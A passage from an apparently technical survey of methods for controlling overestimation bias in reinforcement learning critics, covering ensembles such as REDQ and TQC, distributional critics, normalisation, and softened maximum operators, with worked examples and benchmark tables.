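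In practice the critics share a buffer, so this comparison is harsher than the real one. Lan and colleagues tested Maxmin on Mountain Car, where the agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible, and added random noise to the rewards. Maxmin did about as well as Q-learning, double Q-learning and averaging when there was little noise, and was much more stable when there was a lot. At the highest noise level, Q-learning and averaging did not reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

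On seven small games, a deep version matched or beat the other methods, with clearly higher final scores in three. Lan and colleagues chose the best number of critics, N, between 2 and 9 separately for each game. They tuned the averaging method the same way, but plain DQN has no such setting. In two of the games where they compared different values of N, using more critics slowed early learning but improved final play.

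### One critic selects, the others value

Ensemble bootstrapped Q-learning, or EBQL, extends double Q-learning from two critics to K. The critic being updated selects the next action, and all the others together value it:

a\* = argmax_a′ Q_k(s′,a′)

r + γ (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠k} Q_j(s′,a\*)

With K = 2, this is double Q-learning. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (Peer, Tessler and colleagues, 2021) uses the same argument as for the double estimator to prove that the corresponding estimator for a single decision is never too high on average.

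Adding critics changes how the data is split between selecting an option and estimating its value. Double Q-learning uses half for each, while EBQL with five critics uses a fifth for selection and four fifths for estimation. When two options' true values differ by one standard deviation of an estimate made from all the data, going from two sets to five makes a wrong choice more likely, so the average bias goes from −0.31 to −0.38. But the value estimate is much less noisy, and the mean squared error falls from 2.31 to 1.63. When the gap is four standard deviations, selection matters more, and the mean squared error is higher with five sets (2.90) than with two (2.36).

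Peer and colleagues nevertheless found that learned values became less pessimistic as K grew. They used a variant of the textbook two-state task in which all the actions in the second state are equally good, so the experiment leaves out the error caused by selecting a worse action, which more critics should increase.

EBQL with five critics scored higher than both DQN and Double DQN on ten of 11 randomly chosen Atari games and tied with Double DQN on the other. In *Asterix* it reached 22,153, against 5,718 for Double DQN. The DQN and Double DQN scores came from previously published runs. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the study covered only 11 of the usual 57 games and did not measure overestimation on them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from lower bias. Peer and colleagues present EBQL as a better tradeoff between bias and variance, not as a way to eliminate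 bias.

### Why frequent updates are risky

Experience is hard to collect on a real robot, which is a reason to learn more from each step. The *update-to-data ratio* is the number of gradient updates per step of experience. It is 1/4 in DQN and 1 in standard SAC. Model-based methods, which learn a simulator of the task and train partly on its output, had reached ratios of 20 to 40 by 2019.

The danger is greatest early in training, when the buffer is small. Suppose the buffer holds 5,000 transitions and each update uses a batch of 256. At 20 updates per new transition, the critic processes 5,120 transitions for each one added, roughly the size of the whole buffer. By the time the buffer holds 125,000, the first 5,000 transitions have each appeared in about 16,500 batches on average, compared with about 820 at one update per new transition.

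A critic trained this way can fit the random noise in those few transitions very closely. Each update can also propagate its errors about actions that are not in the data. If the target copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update, 20 updates move it 9.5% of the way, so an inflated value can spread much further through the targets before the robot collects the experience that would correct it. If the actor also updates 20 times per step, it finds the overrated actions sooner.

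Chen and colleagues found that SAC could easily diverge if it trained at a high ratio from the start, so they collected 5,000 random transitions before training. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, SAC improved slightly at ratios of 5 and 10 but became much worse at 20, where its bias was larger and more erratic.

More updates can hurt performance even at much lower ratios. Deep Double Q-learning, for example, played worse at an update ratio of 1/4 than at its usual 1/8. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that updating less often reduces overfitting, because the algorithm samples each transition fewer times, and also slows changes in the policy and the data it collects.

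### Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning

Chen and colleagues designed Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning, or REDQ, to make a ratio of 20 workable without a simulator. It trains N = 10 critics. For each update it draws M = 2 of them at random and uses the lower of their estimates:

r + γ( min_{i∈𝓜} Q_i′(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) )

where 𝓜 is the random pair and the last term is SAC's entropy bonus. All ten critics then move towards this one target. The actor trains on the average of all ten and updates only once per step of experience.

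If the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the bias of the target depends only on M, the number of critics in the minimum, and raising M from 1 moves the bias from positive towards negative. Adding critics while keeping M = 2 leaves this bias unchanged and makes their average less noisy. In Maxmin, every added critic also joins the minimum, so adding critics also changes the bias.

The independence assumption is optimistic, since all ten critics share a buffer and a target and differ only in their starting parameters. Even so, measurements showed that REDQ underestimated its returns by only a small, nearly constant amount for most of training, and the bias barely varied across states.

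Two comparisons at the same update ratio show that REDQ needs both its large ensemble and its minimum over critics. SAC with 20 updates takes a minimum but has only two critics, and its bias fluctuated and varied widely between states. A ten-critic ensemble that averages without a minimum had a smaller spread of bias than SAC and learned faster on Ant and Humanoid, the hardest tasks. It still did not match REDQ, even though its mean bias on Ant was slightly closer to zero than REDQ's.

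REDQ needed far less experience than standard SAC. The table shows how many steps each algorithm took to reach a given score. In the last column, a separate network gives the actor and critics extra learned features.

| Task and score | SAC, 1 update per step | REDQ | REDQ with learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3,500 | 933,000 | 116,000 | |
| Walker2d, 3,500 | 440,000 | 141,000 | |
| Ant, 5,000 | 771,000 | 153,000 | 106,000 |
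| Humanoid, 5,000 | 945,000 | 255,000 | 134,000 |

REDQ needs less experience than SAC but much more computation. It makes 200 critic updates per step (20 for each of ten critics), compared with 2 for SAC. On Ant, it reached the target score with a fifth of the data SAC needed but about 20 times as many critic updates.

MBPO, a model-based method that also makes 20 updates per step, is the fairer comparison for REDQ. REDQ's final score was higher on three of the four tasks but lower on Ant, at 5,369 against 5,774. REDQ had fewer parameters on every task, and MBPO took about 75% longer to run.

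### Which parts of REDQ matter

Most of the ablations used Ant and five runs per setting. Five critics were enough to stabilise the bias considerably, and larger ensembles generally did better. Chen and colleagues also varied M, including fractional values. With M = 1.5, each target uses one critic half the time and two critics the other half, which gives finer control than whole numbers allow. M = 2 worked best overall, and larger values made the estimates so low that learning suffered.

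Using the minimum of the whole ensemble, as Maxmin does, failed on Ant with more than three critics. The underestimates built up quickly and the critics became unstable. Extra critics probably have much less overestimation to offset in this setting, because an actor that takes small gradient steps falls far short of searching every action. The formula behind Lan and colleagues' table assumes that full search, so the table's pattern of more actions calling for more critics does not necessarily extend to a continuous range, which has infinitely many actions.

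The random choice of critics matters less in REDQ than its name suggests. Drawing one of five fixed pairs worked about as well as drawing any two of the ten critics. Another variant averaged the minimum over all 45 possible pairs, which gives the lowest estimate a weight of 20% and the highest a weight of zero. This variant did clearly worse on Ant, but the differences on other tasks were small, and it did slightly better on one. Chen and colleagues speculate that randomness limits overfitting or helps exploration.

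Updating the actor only once per step made the bias lower and steadier for both algorithms. It always improved SAC's returns at the high update ratio, but REDQ's returns rose on two tasks and fell slightly on the other two. Updating the actor less often seems to matter most when the critics are noisy.

### Dropout in place of extra critics

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get the benefit of ten critics from two. Their algorithm, DroQ, uses *dropout*, which switches off a random part of a network on each pass. One network then gives slightly different estimates every time, as if the algorithm were drawing from a larger ensemble. DroQ also applies layer normalisation after each dropout layer. Its target is

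r + γ( min( Q₁^drop(s′,a′), Q₂^drop(s′,a′) ) − α log π(a′|s′) )

and it keeps REDQ's 20 updates per step. The learning curves nearly coincided on Walker2d and Ant. DroQ was better on Hopper, and REDQ was slightly better on Humanoid. Both kept their bias closer to zero than SAC did at the same update ratio.

The computing times below are for one step of experience on Ant, including all 20 updates:

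| Algorithm | Critics | Critic updates per step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC at a ratio of 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.89 s |
| DroQ | 2 | 40 | 0.95 s |
| REDQ | 10 | 200 | 2.34 s |

DroQ thus avoids most of the computation that the ensemble adds, but it still makes 20 times as many critic updates as standard SAC.

Hiraoka and colleagues also tested a single critic that used dropout without layer normalisation or a minimum over critics. Its bias was further from zero on every task than that of the version with both features. This comparison does not separate the effects of the two features, but Hiraoka and colleagues report that a second critic and layer normalisation each help.

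### Changing the size of the minimum during training

REDQ fixes M, the number of critics in the minimum, before training, although the amount of overestimation changes as the policy and the critics improve. *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (2023) describes AdaEQ, an algorithm that estimates the critics' error at each iteration and adjusts M to keep the bias near zero. A parameter c sets how much bias it tolerates. With c = 0, M grows until the minimum covers all N critics, and AdaEQ becomes Maxmin.

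AdaEQ replaces the choice of M with the choice of c, which is easier to interpret but still has to be set. A single error estimate can't correct for biases that differ between states, and a noisy estimate may move M in the wrong direction. AdaEQ also doesn't reduce training, because it has to keep all N critics ready for use.

### Normalisation as a rival explanation

DroQ's results raise the possibility that a high update ratio never required a large ensemble. DroQ and SAC both take the lower of two estimates, so at the same ratio they differ mainly in the design of their critics. The learned features in REDQ also support this idea, since they nearly halved the experience needed on Humanoid without changing the target formula. Nauman and colleagues' results with layer normalisation are further evidence, although the technique performed poorly on some tasks.

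In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) found that the critic's values diverged early in training, even for actions in the data. They traced this to overestimated unseen actions and to momentum in the optimiser, which keeps pushing parameters in the direction of recent updates. Earlier work had blamed the failure on overfitting to the first experiences. Rescaling the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed length restored learning at high update ratios without resetting the networks.

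A critic's output is typically a weighted sum of its last hidden features, Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a). Without normalisation, an unfamiliar action can produce very large features and so a very large value. If φ is normalised to length 1, no estimate can exceed the length of w. Unlike taking the minimum over several critics, this limits extreme errors on unseen actions without lowering ordinary estimates. The estimates can still be wrong, since w can grow and an error within the limit can mislead the actor.

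CrossQ, which Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues published in 2024, reduces computation further. It adds *batch normalisation*, which rescales signals using their average and spread across a batch, and removes the target networks. With two critics and one update per step, it matched or exceeded the sample efficiency of REDQ and DroQ while making a hundredth as many critic updates as REDQ.

CrossQ builds on SAC and still takes the minimum of two critics, so its success suggests that a large ensemble is unnecessary but doesn't show that the minimum is. When Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) raised CrossQ's update ratio, batch normalisation alone did not prevent training difficulties, so they added *weight normalisation*, which fixes the size of the network's weights, to make training scale reliably. Computation then rises with the number of updates again, but without REDQ's fivefold increase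 in critics.

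## Critics that learn the distribution of returns

The critics described so far predict one number for each action, its expected return. A *distributional critic* predicts how likely each possible return is. When the delivery robot drives to the storeroom for a heavy parcel, its return is 18 half the time and 0 the other half. An ordinary critic can at best predict the average, 9, while a distributional critic can predict both outcomes.

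### Two ways to represent a distribution

A *categorical* critic has a fixed list of possible returns and outputs a probability for each. The best-known example, C51 (2017), uses 51 evenly spaced values. Suppose the robot's critic uses only 0, 10 and 20, and it has learned that the heavy parcel earns 0 or 20 with probability 0.5 each. To find the target for the drive, the algorithm discounts these returns to 0 and 18. Since 18 is not on the list, the algorithm splits its probability between the two nearest values, giving four fifths to 20 and one fifth to 10. The target is then 0.5 on 0, 0.1 on 10 and 0.4 on 20, which still averages 9. Training reduces the *cross-entropy* between target and prediction, the standard loss for classification.

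A *quantile* critic fixes the probabilities and learns the values. With four quantiles, each value stands for a quarter of the probability, and a perfect critic would predict 0, 0, 18 and 18 for the drive. The quantiles have fractions τ of 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. A target above the current value pulls it up with weight τ, and a target below pulls it down with weight 1 − τ. For τ = 7/8, the upward pull is seven times as strong as the downward pull, so the value settles where only one target in eight is higher. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that this method needs no fixed range of returns.

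With either kind of critic, the policy normally uses the average of the predicted distribution. When predictions are stored in a table, the average of a categorical distribution follows the ordinary Q-learning update exactly, as long as no return falls outside the list. Predicting a distribution therefore doesn't by itself remove maximization bias.

### Chance and ignorance

The spread of a predicted distribution describes how much returns vary, but it is easily mistaken for the error in the distribution's average. After 10,000 tries of the heavy parcel, the rewards still have a standard deviation of 10, but their average has a standard error of only 0.1. If the robot knew every average exactly, taking the maximum would cause no bias, however much the returns varied. Conversely, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to exact values and got overestimates even though the task had no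 randomness.

Randomness in the rewards matters indirectly, because more variable rewards take more tries to average out. For their two-sided task with normally distributed rewards, Döring and colleagues calculate that after N tries of each action, the variance of the learned distribution averages σ², regardless of N. The error of an average, however, shrinks as σ/√N. The learned spread can therefore show which of several actions tried equally often has the noisiest estimate, but not how much the robot still has to learn about any of them.

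### Dropping the highest quantiles

*Truncated quantile critics*, or TQC, uses the predicted distribution to lower the target. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, built it on SAC with five critics of 25 quantiles each. For the next state and action, the algorithm pools all 125 values, sorts them and drops the highest ten, or two per critic. The remaining 115 give the targets

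y_i = r + γ( z_(i) − α log π(a′|s′) ), for i = 1, …, 115

where z_(i) is the i-th lowest value and the last term is SAC's entropy bonus. Each critic then learns 25 quantiles of these 115 targets. The actor trains on the average of all 125 values, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and a second truncation would lower the estimates twice.

Pooling the critics' quantiles before dropping the highest removes more from a critic with very high estimates than from the others. The critic that lost the most in a given state accounted for 35% of the dropped values, and the one that lost the least for 9%. Averaged over all states, each critic lost about the same share, so different critics overestimate in different states.

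Kuznetsov and colleagues object that taking the minimum over critics is coarse, because the number of critics must be a whole number, and wasteful, because it ignores every estimate except the lowest. REDQ later addressed the first objection by varying the number at random between updates. The table shows how much each method lowers the target for one action chosen in advance. In the middle column, returns are deterministic and the critics have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. In the last column, the critics are exact and the returns are normal with standard deviation s.

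| Target | Only ignorance | Only chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five critics, nothing dropped | 0 | 0 |
| Five critics, 1 quantile dropped per critic | −0.05σ | −0.09s |
| Five critics, 2 dropped per critic | −0.10σ | −0.16s |
| Five critics, 5 dropped per critic | −0.29σ | −0.34s |
| Lowest of two critics | −0.56σ | 0 |
| Lowest of five critics | −1.16σ | 0 |

Truncation gives finer control, but it also lowers estimates that are already correct. Kuznetsov and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since states with variable returns tend to be overestimated more. The benefit depends on the critics also estimating those variable returns poorly. For the heavy parcel, dropping the top 8% of an exact distribution lowers the average from 10 to 9.1, which lowers the estimated value of the drive from 9 to 8.2. Dropping 20% lowers the drive's value to 6.75, so the robot prefers the waiting parcel in the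 hall, which earns 8.

### What TQC achieved

Kuznetsov and colleagues first compared methods on a task with a single state and actions between −1 and 1, where they could calculate the true values. Each critic trained on 50 sampled rewards. They tested averaging 3 to 50 critics, taking the minimum of 2 to 10 critics, and dropping 0 to 16 of 25 quantiles. Dropping quantiles gave the smallest bias and the most even errors. However, the rewards were equally noisy for every action, so the test could not show whether a method unfairly penalizes actions with more variable rewards.

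On simulated robots, TQC scored higher than the leading algorithms of the time. These are average returns over ten runs:

| Task | Dropped per critic | TQC | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 | 3,710 | 2,860 | 3,310 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 18,090 | 12,410 | 15,120 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 7,030 | 5,760 | 5,110 |
| Ant | 2 | 8,010 | 6,160 | 5,680 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 9,540 | 7,760 | 5,400 |

Kuznetsov and colleagues chose how many of the highest return estimates to drop separately for each task. On HalfCheetah the best number was zero, so truncation contributed nothing to TQC's large lead there. TD3 had also done slightly better on that task without clipping. TQC's critics were also larger than SAC's. With five critics, TQC took 32.4 seconds per 1,000 training steps on Walker2d, compared with 9.5 for SAC.

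To separate the effects of these changes, Kuznetsov and colleagues added them to SAC one at a time on Humanoid and Walker2d, with four runs each. Larger critics alone did not reliably help. Predicting quantiles improved results on both tasks, especially Humanoid, even when the target still came from the critic with the lower average. Replacing that minimum with truncation made results steadier on Walker2d and seemed to reduce the variation between runs on Humanoid. Pooling before dropping worked better on Humanoid, while dropping before pooling seemed better on Walker2d. Extra critics helped on both tasks, but the gains levelled off at about three.

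With five critics, TQC worked best when it dropped two or three quantiles per critic, and clearly worse when it dropped none. Kuznetsov and colleagues also tried to match TQC by changing the number of critics in SAC's minimum, with both small and large networks, but no number improved on SAC's published results. This supports the case for finer control of overestimation, although these versions of SAC also lacked the quantile predictions that had helped so much on Humanoid.

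### Truncation in later work

*Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that TQC is sensitive to the number of quantiles dropped and that the best number differs between tasks. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point, but credits TQC with fine-grained control of overestimation.

Researchers still use truncation with newer critics. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) train critics that predict the distribution of returns and of their slopes with respect to the action. They draw samples from two of these critics and discard the highest before forming the target.

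Other methods combine a distributional critic with the minimum instead. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) tested the two parts separately on three locomotion tasks and found that the best results needed both. This suggests that a distributional critic still benefits from some downward correction, but does not show whether truncation would work better than the minimum. Hwang and Hong report that a two-critic version of their expectile method outperformed TQC.

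### Letting the variance set the step size

The distributional soft actor-critic, or DSAC, drops nothing and has only one critic. Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, claim that learning the variance of returns reduces overestimation by making updates smaller. Their critic predicts a normal distribution with mean Q and standard deviation σ, and training makes the observed targets as probable as possible under it. For a target y, this minimises

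(y − Q)²/(2σ²) + log σ

The first term is the ordinary squared error divided by σ², so the mean moves in proportion to (y − Q)/σ² instead of y − Q. If one ordinary update would add an overestimate of Δ, the distributional update adds Δ/σ², which is a quarter as much when σ = 2.

The derivation covers only one update and assumes a small learning rate and random errors that average zero and do not depend on the state or action. Smaller steps slow the corrections as well as the errors, so when values are stored in a table, they change how fast an estimate moves but not where it settles. Suppose the target is always too high by 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 10 updates, an initially correct estimate is too high by 0.65 with ordinary steps and by 0.22 with σ = 2. After 200 updates, both are too high by at least 0.99.

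Smaller steps can still help in the long run because they average out more of the noise, leaving less noise for the maximum to select. Lower learning rates reduced overestimation in this way in the maze experiments.

The damping also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies σ by 10, which makes each update 100 times smaller relative to the values being learned. Dividing by σ² makes the updates larger when σ is below 1, so Duan and colleagues keep σ at or above 1.

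Duan and colleagues compared DSAC with three versions of SAC that differed in how they trained the critic. The table gives average final returns over five runs, with the bias in brackets as a percentage of the true value. They measured bias only on the first 200 states of episodes lasting up to 1,000 steps, so the time limit should have had little effect.

| Critic | Humanoid | Ant | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
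|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary critic | 8,525 (+16%) | 6,783 (+9%) | 2,176 (+944%) | 16,445 (+1.6%) |
| Lower of two critics | 9,019 (−10%) | 7,856 (−4%) | 5,878 (−1%) | 17,300 (−1.0%) |
| Double Q-learning | 9,844 (−5%) | 7,682 (−17%) | 5,881 (−13%) | 16,926 (−0.3%) |
| DSAC | 10,824 (+5%) | 9,547 (+3%) | 6,920 (+18%) | 17,479 (−0.3%) |

DSAC had less bias and higher returns than a single ordinary critic on all four tasks. Lower bias cannot fully explain why it also outperformed using the lower of two critics' estimates, because on Walker2d its returns were higher even though its bias was much larger.

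The same group later revised DSAC in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), acknowledging that it was sometimes unstable and needed the reward scale adjusted for each task. Part of the instability came from training the mean on randomly drawn returns, so the new version uses the average of the target distribution instead. It also adjusts the size of updates to the typical variance. Finally, it trains two distributional critics and uses the one with the lower mean, so learning the variance had evidently not removed the need to take a minimum. The group expects this choice to cause slight underestimation.

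### Choosing how much double estimation to apply

Döring and colleagues use the predicted variance to decide how far to trust the ordinary maximum. Their algorithm, ADDQ, trains two distributional critics, A and B. To update A, it selects the next action with A's averages and then mixes the two predicted distributions for that action, with weight β on A's and 1 − β on B's, as weighted double Q-learning does with single estimates. The weight depends on the variance of the action being updated, averaged over both critics and divided by the average variance of all actions in the same state:

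| Relative variance | β |
|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Above 1.25 | 0.25 |

If the returns in the two-sided task have a variance of 1 on the left and 4 on the right, the average variance is 2.5 and the relative variances are 0.4 and 1.6. ADDQ then uses β = 0.75 for "left" and 0.25 for "right", where the maximum is likely to be more inflated.

This rule responds to randomness in the returns, so it can apply the stronger correction to the more accurate estimate. Suppose the robot has tried one action 10,000 times, with a standard deviation of 2 in its returns, and another only ten times, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the mean return is 0.02 for the first action and 0.32 for the second, but ADDQ corrects the first more strongly.

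Döring and colleagues designed a small grid to be difficult for both parent methods, with a false goal and a region of low but highly variable rewards. Q-learning overestimated the value of the variable region and spent much of its time there, while double Q-learning underestimated values. ADDQ had a much smaller bias than either. With either categorical or quantile critics, it scored higher overall than both parent methods on ten Atari games, with ten runs each, and never failed completely on a game. The weights and thresholds stayed the same throughout.

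On five simulated robot tasks, ADDQ improved a version of SAC with quantile critics but performed far worse than the version that used the lower of two critics' estimates. Döring and colleagues had expected this, because overestimation is more severe in these tasks and ADDQ only mixes two methods that correct it too little. They suggest using the local variance to set the number of quantiles that TQC drops.

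### Capping values with a fixed range

A categorical critic can't predict an average above the highest value on its list. In the corridor example, where no return exceeds 1, the estimates rose towards 3.3. A categorical critic with a range from 0 to 1 could not produce estimates above 1, but it could still overestimate within that range. For example, it could predict 0.9 for a state 300 steps from the end, whose true value is 0.05.

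A critic can have the cap without learning a distribution of returns. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) converts the usual single-number target into probabilities on fixed values, so that the critic trains as a classifier. The *two-hot* method divides the probability between the two nearest values. With values at 0, 5 and 10, a target of 5.4 becomes 0.92 on 5 and 0.08 on 10. (The paper's printed formula swaps the two weights.) Another method, HL-Gauss, spreads the probability over about six neighbouring values in the shape of a normal curve.

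Farebrother and colleagues compared these methods on 60 Atari games. HL-Gauss scored highest, followed by C51, DQN trained on squared error, and the two-hot version. They conclude that much of C51's advantage over squared error probably comes from its classification loss, since HL-Gauss did better without modeling the distribution of returns.

The cap doesn't explain the improvement either, because training the bounded output on squared error did not improve scores. HL-Gauss also lost its advantage over squared error when the games were made deterministic by removing a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. This suggests that classification helps mainly by fitting noisy targets less closely, which may also leave fewer errors for the maximum to select.

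A range that is too narrow causes underestimation and can reverse the order of actions. If the robot's list stops at 10, a return of 20 from the heavy parcel is counted as 10. The parcel's average return falls from 10 to 5, so the robot chooses the light parcel, which earns 6. Collecting more data does not correct this error.

A range that is too wide makes the cap useless and the actions' values harder to tell apart. With 51 possible returns evenly spaced between −1,000 and 1,000, neighbouring returns are 40 apart. A difference of 1 between the values of two actions then changes the predicted probabilities by only 0.025. A return that is always 10 is represented as a probability of 0.75 on 0 and 0.25 on 40, which has the right average but a standard deviation of 17. An algorithm such as ADDQ would treat that spread as randomness in the task.

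Even a range of returns that is safe in theory may be too wide to prevent much overestimation. The convergence proof for ADDQ requires the critic's list of possible returns to cover every return that the rewards allow. For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the list must span −100 to 100. These are also the limits that define soft divergence, and a critic can overestimate heavily within them.

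## Softer alternatives to the maximum, and entropy bonuses

The maximum gives all its weight to the highest estimate, so one upward error can determine the target. Softer operators also give weight to the lower estimates, and a *temperature* controls how much. The formulas below use its inverse, β. In the example, three actions each have a true value of 0, their estimates are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and β is 1.

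| Operator | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | maxᵢ xᵢ | 0.80 |
| Boltzmann average | Σᵢ xᵢ exp(βxᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(βxᵢ) | 0.37 |
| Mellowmax | (1/β) ln( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(βxᵢ) ) | 0.19 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ | 0.00 |
| Log-sum-exp | (1/β) ln Σᵢ exp(βxᵢ) | 1.29 |

Many papers call the Boltzmann average "softmax". As β grows, the Boltzmann average, mellowmax and log-sum-exp all approach the maximum. As β shrinks to 0, the first two approach the mean, while log-sum-exp grows without limit.

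### The bonus inside log-sum-exp

Log-sum-exp is the most that a policy can get from these estimates if it also receives a bonus of 1/β times its *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. It is higher than the maximum because it includes this bonus, so the difference is not necessarily overestimation. The best policy here picks the three actions with probabilities 0.61, 0.25 and 0.14. It gets 0.37 from the estimates and 0.92 from the bonus, for a total of 1.29.

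The entropy of a choice among n actions is at most ln n, so the bonus is at most (ln n)/β, or 1.10 in this case. The log-sum-exp of the true values, which are all 0, is also 1.10. That is the correct answer under the changed objective, so only the remaining 0.19 is estimation error. Mellowmax has the same error because it is log-sum-exp minus the constant (ln n)/β.

Entropy bonuses accumulate like rewards. If a task has three actions in every state, no rewards, and γ = 0.99, its entropy-regularized action values are 0.99 × 1.10/0.01, or about 109. Any returns used to measure the bias of these values must therefore include the bonus.

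The changed objective can still reduce the reward the agent earns. At β = 1, a room with 20 options that each yield zero reward has a value of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the agent prefers it to a certain reward of 2.

Log-sum-exp does overestimate if the policy never receives the entropy bonus. Pan, Cai and Huang (2020), in *Softmax Deep Double Deterministic Policy Gradients*, tested a single-critic version of SAC with a log-sum-exp target and a deterministic policy, which has no entropy. This version overestimated its returns more than DDPG did.

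### The price when one action is best

When actions have equal true values, the Boltzmann average and mellowmax overestimate less than the maximum. If one action is better, they also give weight to worse ones, which pulls the target down. The table gives the average bias, relative to the better of two true values, for β = 1 and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap between true values | Maximum | Boltzmann average | Mellowmax |
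|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | +0.36 | +0.21 |
| 1 | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.65 |

As the gap between the two action values grows, the Boltzmann average approaches the maximum, because the worse action's weight shrinks exponentially. Mellowmax remains below the maximum, by an amount that approaches (ln 2)/β, which is also how far it is below log-sum-exp.

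Bootstrapping enlarges the shortfall even when there is no noise. Suppose every action leads back to the same state, one action earns 1 and the others earn 0. With γ = 0.99, the state is worth 100, but softened targets give these values:

| Actions | β | Boltzmann average | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73.1 | 62.0 |
| 18 | 1 | 13.8 | 9.1 |
| 18 | 10 | 99.9 | 71.1 |

The ranking of actions within this state stays correct, but an agent choosing between this state and a guaranteed reward of 50 would pick the wrong one at β = 1 with 18 actions.

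### Which operators guarantee convergence

Tabular Q-learning converges partly because the maximum is a *non-expansion*, which means that if no estimate changes by more than d, the maximum doesn't either. With discounting, repeated updates then lead to a single solution. The mean, mellowmax and log-sum-exp are also non-expansions. Mellowmax is one because a small increase in one action's estimate raises it by that increase times the action's Boltzmann weight, and these weights are positive and add up to 1.

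The Boltzmann average lacks this property because raising an estimate also increases its weight in the average. With estimates of 2.4 and 0 and β = 1, a small increase in the first raises the average by 1.10 times as much. At γ = 0.98, the target rises by 1.08 times the increase, so a difference between two sets of estimates can grow instead of shrinking.

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed mellowmax because Boltzmann updates can have more than one stable solution. In their two-state example with γ = 0.98, Boltzmann updates at β = 16.55 have two, and Sarsa with a Boltzmann policy kept jumping between them. Mellowmax had one solution and approached it quickly.

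Such failures seem to be uncommon. Asadi and Littman generated 200 random tasks and applied each operator repeatedly. The Boltzmann average failed to settle within 1,000 iterations in eight tasks and had more than one solution in three tasks. Mellowmax always settled, taking 201 iterations on average, compared with 232 for the Boltzmann average.

Song, Parr and Carin (2018) prove in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* that even if Boltzmann updates never converge, their values end up no higher than the optimal values and at most a bounded amount below them. The bound is too loose to help in a typical Atari setting. With 18 actions, β = 10, γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 140, although no return can exceed 100.

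### Softened targets in deep Q-networks

Song and colleagues replaced the maximum in DQN's target with the Boltzmann average or mellowmax. The agent explored with the same ε-greedy policy, so any difference came from the target. They tried β = 1, 5 and 10 and reported the best result for each game, averaged over five runs.

| Game | Maximum | Boltzmann average | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 |
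| Ms. Pacman | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 |

Both operators beat the maximum in all six games, though the comparison favours them because the best β was chosen afterwards. The Boltzmann average also generally beat Double DQN, despite its weaker convergence guarantee. In *Asterix*, overestimation eventually made DQN's gradients explode, but this did not happen with the Boltzmann average.

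The Boltzmann average lowered DQN's value estimates, as Song and colleagues' theory predicts. They prove that for tied actions it never overestimates more than the maximum, and that its overestimation grows with β. Lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate, however. When they added the Boltzmann average to Double DQN, too small a β did great damage in two games:

| Game | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | Maximum |
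|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 3,477 | 10,266 | 6,588 | 5,524 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 2,701 | 6,254 | 5,695 |

Song and colleagues attribute the low score in *Asterix* at β = 1 to underestimation. The best β was 5 in one game and 10 in the other.

### From soft to hard

The right β also changes during training, because estimates become less noisy as data accumulate. G-learning, which Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, introduced, therefore starts with a soft target and gradually hardens it. Written for rewards instead of costs, its target is

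r + (γ/β) ln Σ_a′ ρ(a′|s′) exp( βG(s′,a′) )

where G is the table of estimates and ρ is a *prior policy*, chosen before training. The formula penalises policies for departing from ρ. If ρ picks every action equally often, it is mellowmax. A better-informed prior can give less weight to actions that are usually bad, such as walking into a wall.

Fox and colleagues argue that some β always makes the target unbiased. At β = 0 the target is an average over the prior policy and is too low on average, while at β = ∞ it is the maximum and is too high. The target rises continuously with β, so it must pass through the correct value in between. The argument does not provide a way to find this β, which can differ between states.

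With two actions, the Boltzmann average is unbiased at β = Δ/σ² if the true values differ by Δ and the errors are normal with variance σ². The average equals the midpoint of the two estimates plus (d/2) tanh(βd/2), where d is the estimated gap. Someone who knew the size of the true gap but not its direction would use the tanh term at this β as their best guess of which action is better, on a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplying d by this guess gives Δ on average, so the whole expression averages to the better true value.

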